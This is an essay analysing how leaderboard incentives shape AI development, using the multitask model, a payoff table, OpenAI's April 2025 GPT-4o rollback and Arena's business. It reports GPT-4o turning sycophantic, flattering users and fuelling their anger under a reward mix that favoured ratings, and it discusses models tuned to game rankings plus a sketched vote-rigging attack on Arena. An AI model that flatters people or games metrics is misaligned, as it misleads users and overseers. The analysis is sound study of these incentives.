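In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a multitask model in which a worker divides effort between several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them and ties pay to those. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test results, for example, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

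A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work at an AI company. A research team puts effort a into making a chatbot's answers appealing, which raises its Arena score, and effort q into making them accurate, which nobody measures. The company rewards each unit of a with b, in bonuses or better chances of promotion. The team also cares about accuracy for its own sake and values each unit of q at m. It chooses a and q to maximise

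b × a + m × q − (a² + q²)/2 − k × a × q

The last two terms are the cost of the effort. Because of the squares, each extra unit of work costs more than the one before. The number k, between 0 and 1, describes how much work on one task adds to the cost of the other, since the same people and computers have to do both. As long as neither result is negative, the team's best choice is

a = (b − km)/(1 − k²)

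q = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

Raising b therefore lowers q whenever k is above zero. With m = 6 and k = 0.5, the team's choices are:

| Reward for appeal (b) | Effort on appeal (a) | Effort on accuracy (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

Total effort doubles from 6 to 12, so a manager would see the team working harder and its score rising. The team has responded to a reward that covers only half of its job. It hasn't cheated, and it still cares about accuracy.

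Real voters do notice some errors, so a leaderboard gives some credit for accuracy. If a unit of accuracy adds s times as much to the score as a unit of appeal, the second formula becomes

q = (m + (s − k)b)/(1 − k²)

A stronger reward now raises accuracy if s is greater than k and lowers it if s is less than k. The same bonus could therefore improve a coding model whose tests catch most bugs but harm a chatbot whose voters rarely check facts.

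Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best contract has no bonus in the extreme case where the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work and people will do some of both for a fixed salary. In less extreme cases, an employer can weaken the bonus, start measuring the neglected task, or give the two tasks to different people. An AI company could separate the tasks by letting a team that gains nothing from the score stop a release.

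### Why one company loses by stopping alone

A company that accepted this argument might still hesitate to stop rewarding rank, because its rivals might keep doing so. The payoff table below illustrates this with invented profits. Two companies compete for customers worth 12 in total. If both tune their models for rank, or neither does, they split the customers equally. If only one does, it takes customers worth 3 from the other. Tuning costs a company 2, partly in computing and partly in customers who leave because the answers are worse. Each cell gives company A's profit, then company B's.

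| | B builds for quality | B tunes for rank |
|---|---|---|
| A builds for quality | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A tunes for rank | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

A earns more by tuning whether B tunes (4 instead of 3) or not (7 instead of 6). B is in the same position, so both tune and earn 4 each, although they would earn 6 each if neither did. If A then stops alone, its profit drops to 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two companies could agree to stop, but neither could easily tell whether the other had stopped, because companies tune their models in private.

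The result depends on how many customers a better rank attracts. If it attracted customers worth only 1, a company that tuned alone would earn 7 − 2, or 5, and would do better to build for quality whatever its rival did. Leaderboard operators can also make tuning less rewarding. Style control, for instance, reduces what every company can gain from longer answers, so no company has to be the first to give them up.

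### Accounts from inside the companies

Edwin Chen, the founder and chief executive of Surge AI, says in Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025) that some companies optimise for academic benchmarks they don't think matter much, because their marketing teams have to show progress on the tests that every rival quotes. He says they do this even if ignoring the tests would make the model better at real tasks, while other companies refuse and optimise for those tasks instead.

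Chen has also said that researchers tell him they will be promoted only if they raise a model's leaderboard rank, even when they expect this to make the model less accurate. This would be a clear example of the multitask problem, but the account is second-hand, and he names neither the researchers nor their employers. He is well placed to hear such accounts because Surge sells training data to the leading AI companies, but he also has a reason to repeat them. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Surge, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Chen's account is believable, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

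Another of his observations is easier to check. He pointed out in late 2025 that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble reading PDF files. He thinks this is because olympiad problems have clear answers, which make progress easy to measure, while real documents are messy. The multitask model would predict this gap, though reading PDFs may also be harder for these systems than it looks.

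Business Insider had better evidence for its July 2025 report on xAI, which makes the Grok models. It obtained documents from a project in which contractors, hired through a Scale AI platform, worked to raise Grok's position on WebDev Arena, Arena's leaderboard that ranks models on building web pages. Their instructions named a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model to beat.

The documents are stronger evidence than Chen's account because they record the target in writing, but they don't show that Grok got worse. The contractors were improving code for web pages. Visitors to WebDev Arena can try a page before voting, which makes some faults easier to spot than a wrong date in a long answer, so a higher rank there may well have meant better pages.

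### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company trusting favourable numbers over its own testers is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too agreeable towards users. The company had been aiming at internal metrics, including users' ratings, rather than at Arena or any other public ranking. But it faced the same choice as companies that aim at leaderboards, between a measured result and a judgment that was hard to measure.

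OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it uses reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, which reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

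An invented example shows how several harmless changes could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a candid one on the main signal but 3 points higher on users' ratings. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, flattery earns the higher reward when

3(1 − w) > 2w

which means when w is below 0.6. A change that lowers w from 0.70 to 0.62 leaves the candid answer ahead. A second change of the same size lowers w to 0.54, and training begins to favour flattery. A company that tested the two changes separately would not have noticed. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

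Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks, and the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and looking at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and according to the review, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

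OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and admitted in its review that "this was the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's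 use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Citing employees, the New York Times reported in November 2025 that the update, known inside OpenAI as HH, had done well in the A/B test partly because people were more likely to come back to it each day. It also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. The testers' warning sounds clearer in this account than in OpenAI's review. OpenAI has not published the A/B test results or said how many testers objected, so outsiders can't tell how one-sided the evidence looked at the time.

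OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It would explain the known limitations of every update, large or small.

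These changes follow two of the remedies from the multitask model. OpenAI began to measure the neglected task and gave more authority to people who judge what the metrics don't measure. But the competitive pressure remained. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff about strong competition, and that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The power to block a launch will protect users only if managers use it even when the metrics are good.

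### Who outside the companies rewards a high rank?

In May 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro at a company event as first in every category on Arena. ZDNet Korea recounts this in an article about a study of Arena by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena ranks in launch announcements, as Meta did with Maverick.

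According to ZDNet Korea's summary, Hind argues that AI companies have begun to compete for attention, and that the industry needed a number like newspaper circulation or television ratings. An Arena rank provides one that doesn't depend on any particular job or setting. Small changes in rank then look like meaningful progress, and developers concentrate on narrowly beating the leader instead of building more useful models. Hind calls optimising a model only to raise its rank "arena gaming".

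His comparison with circulation and ratings is apt because those figures also measure what people chose, not how good it was. But a launch speech is evidence of what a company thinks will impress an audience, not of how it trained the model. Google may simply have built a strong model and then quoted the most flattering number. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led the rankings from Prolific's paid participants and Scale AI's verified users.

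Investors expect the industry to go on caring about these rankings. When Felicis led an investment in Arena in January 2026, a Felicis partner called the company "essential infrastructure for every lab and enterprise" in LMArena's announcement (2026). It is harder to show that investors put money into an AI company because its model ranks first. A high rank may attract them, but so may the customers and revenue that a strong model brings.

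Prediction markets give some people a financial stake in which model ranks first. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model on a certain date, and the sites have used Arena's leaderboard to settle such bets. A share in the winning company typically pays a dollar and shares in the others pay nothing, even if the top two models are practically tied.

This could tempt a bettor to cast dishonest votes. Suppose two models are exactly tied, with 20,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents. One rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate, so about 60 extra wins would put one model a point ahead. The bettor can't choose which models to compare, so if the favoured model appeared in 3% of battles, they would have to go through about 2,000 battles and recognise its answers without seeing its name. Arena would also have to miss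 the pattern. The attack would take a lot of work, but it is not far-fetched. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites work showing that rigged votes can change Arena's rankings.

### Researchers who use rankings they distrust

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers, five of them doctoral students, about how leaderboards affect their daily work. Their fields ranged from language processing to privacy. The paper reports that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One called a ranking a "prior" that limited the search, meaning a starting guess to revise after trying the models.

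Using a leaderboard one doesn't fully trust is sensible if the alternative is to try hundreds of models. A researcher who tests a leaderboard's top ten models will probably find a good one even if the order is wrong. But this still rewards companies for rank. A company whose model comes 15th loses that researcher's custom, however good the model is, because the researcher never tests it.

Pressure from other researchers was strongest in language processing, where all three participants said that paper reviewers expect comparisons with the highest-scoring models. One participant objected that reviewers asked for larger models than a university could afford to run. Participants who worked on privacy or on how people use computers reported no such expectation.

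The "paradox" in the title is weaker than it sounds, because five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about AI leaderboards before the study. The researchers showed them example leaderboards during the interviews, so some may have been describing how they would use a ranking rather than how they had used one. One said they had never checked a ranking. A chart of the interviews shows that only three participants used leaderboards to narrow their choices.

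Recommendations from colleagues mattered more. Seven of the eight participants named them as their main way of choosing a model, and one put their share at 90%. Rankings may still matter indirectly, since a colleague may have found the model on a leaderboard. The study had only eight participants, mostly students and recruited partly through personal contacts, so its results can't be generalised to buyers.

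All the participants also preferred leaderboards based on human votes to fixed tests. They found votes easier to interpret, and one trusted them more because the prompts come from real users. Seven knew that companies can game fixed tests, but only five mentioned vote manipulation. Arena may therefore benefit because people distrust the alternatives, as it did when it began.

### Arena's business

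Arena's income now depends on the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which sells AI companies and other businesses a detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors respond to their models. Arena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models.

The business has grown quickly. The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning that they project a recent rate of income over a full year.

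| Date | New investment | Company valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Before the paid service |
| December 2025 | – | – | $30 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* notes that the December figure is about $2.5 million a month. Arena's customers pay for what they use, which Angelopoulos acknowledges makes revenue less predictable than subscriptions would. Two separate reports agree on the October investment, which Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* cites TechCrunch, and a Chinese report, IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*, says that Arena announced the investment on 8 October.

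Arena has presented itself as neutral throughout this growth. When it raised its first $100 million, it promised a "neutral, open, community-driven platform", according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). The October announcement said the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Web Directions' *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, notes on an interview with Angelopoulos, describes the free public leaderboard as a "charity" and a loss leader for a paid product. Companies can't pay to have a model listed or removed.

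Arena also has a commercial reason to be honest. Its analysis is valuable because people believe that its votes are real and its rankings fair, and a proven case of selling ranks could ruin the company. No such case is known. Google and OpenAI received far more data than smaller developers in early 2025, months before Arena launched the paid service, so payments for it cannot explain the imbalance.

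Companies can't pay Arena for a listing or a higher rank, but they can buy information about what its visitors like and use it to train a model that ranks higher. Some of this information will help them make the model more useful, for example by showing them a kind of programming request it often gets wrong, but some may only help the model please voters. Companies that don't pay have to compete without this information.

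Arena's income also rises when companies run more evaluations, so a strict limit on testing could cost it money. Rules that slow voters down could do the same. Asking every visitor to check the facts would probably produce better votes but fewer of them, and Arena sells the votes. The multitask model applies to the operator here, since votes and revenue are easy to count but it is hard to measure how carefully people vote.

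The founders had practical reasons for relying on the public. Ion Stoica, one of them, said they had asked experts to evaluate models, but almost all declined for lack of time, according to ZDNet Korea. Angelopoulos has defended the choice on principle, arguing that people can have valuable opinions without a doctorate. Both points are fair, but neither addresses how visitors would catch errors in subjects they don't know.

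Fixed tests can have similar conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but its funding was not public at first. It had commissioned 300 problems and could see the questions and answers, apart from a set held back for testing. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.3% when no other model had passed 2%. Having access to the answers does not prove that OpenAI trained on them, so ZDNet Korea goes too far in calling the arrangement obvious cheating. But people reading the score needed to know who had paid for the test.

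Arena could apply that lesson by marking its paying customers on the leaderboard and stating what information each one buys. Customers would keep their advantage, but readers could see whether their ranks tended to rise after they began paying. Smaller developers would benefit more if Arena gave every ranked company the same basic analysis for free and charged only for additional work.

In October 2026 Arena added a category for alignment, which covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task. The category is a promising use of the multitask model's other remedy, which is to measure what the main score leaves out. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. OpenAI also uses Arena's evaluations, which is a good reason for Arena to publish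 enough of its method for others to repeat the test, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

### Companies and buyers that look past the rank

Not every company follows the incentives in the payoff table. Chen says that some refuse to optimise for benchmarks, and OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models are popular despite their mediocre Arena ranks, which suggests that a company can succeed with a poor score when customers judge a model by using it. These examples don't prove that the companies are indifferent to rankings, since Anthropic also quotes its Arena ranks.

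A company that ignores a bad benchmark needs another way to tell whether its models are improving. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests of the most advanced models. Surge has experts work through a model's answers and check its code and equations. This takes longer and costs more than counting votes, but it measures the work that a quick vote misses.

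Buyers can change the incentive too. IT之家 reports that businesses are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own needs. Sadeghi and colleagues found that most of their participants relied on trying models themselves, although the paper gives the number as seven in one place and four in another. Some waited weeks or months before trying a model that had just reached the top of a leaderboard. The most common request, made by seven of the eight participants, was for leaderboards to show what each model costs to use. Every buyer who tests models on real work reduces what a company can gain by tuning for rank. If enough buyers did so, the gain from tuning in the payoff table would fall from 3 to below 2, and building for quality would become more profitable.
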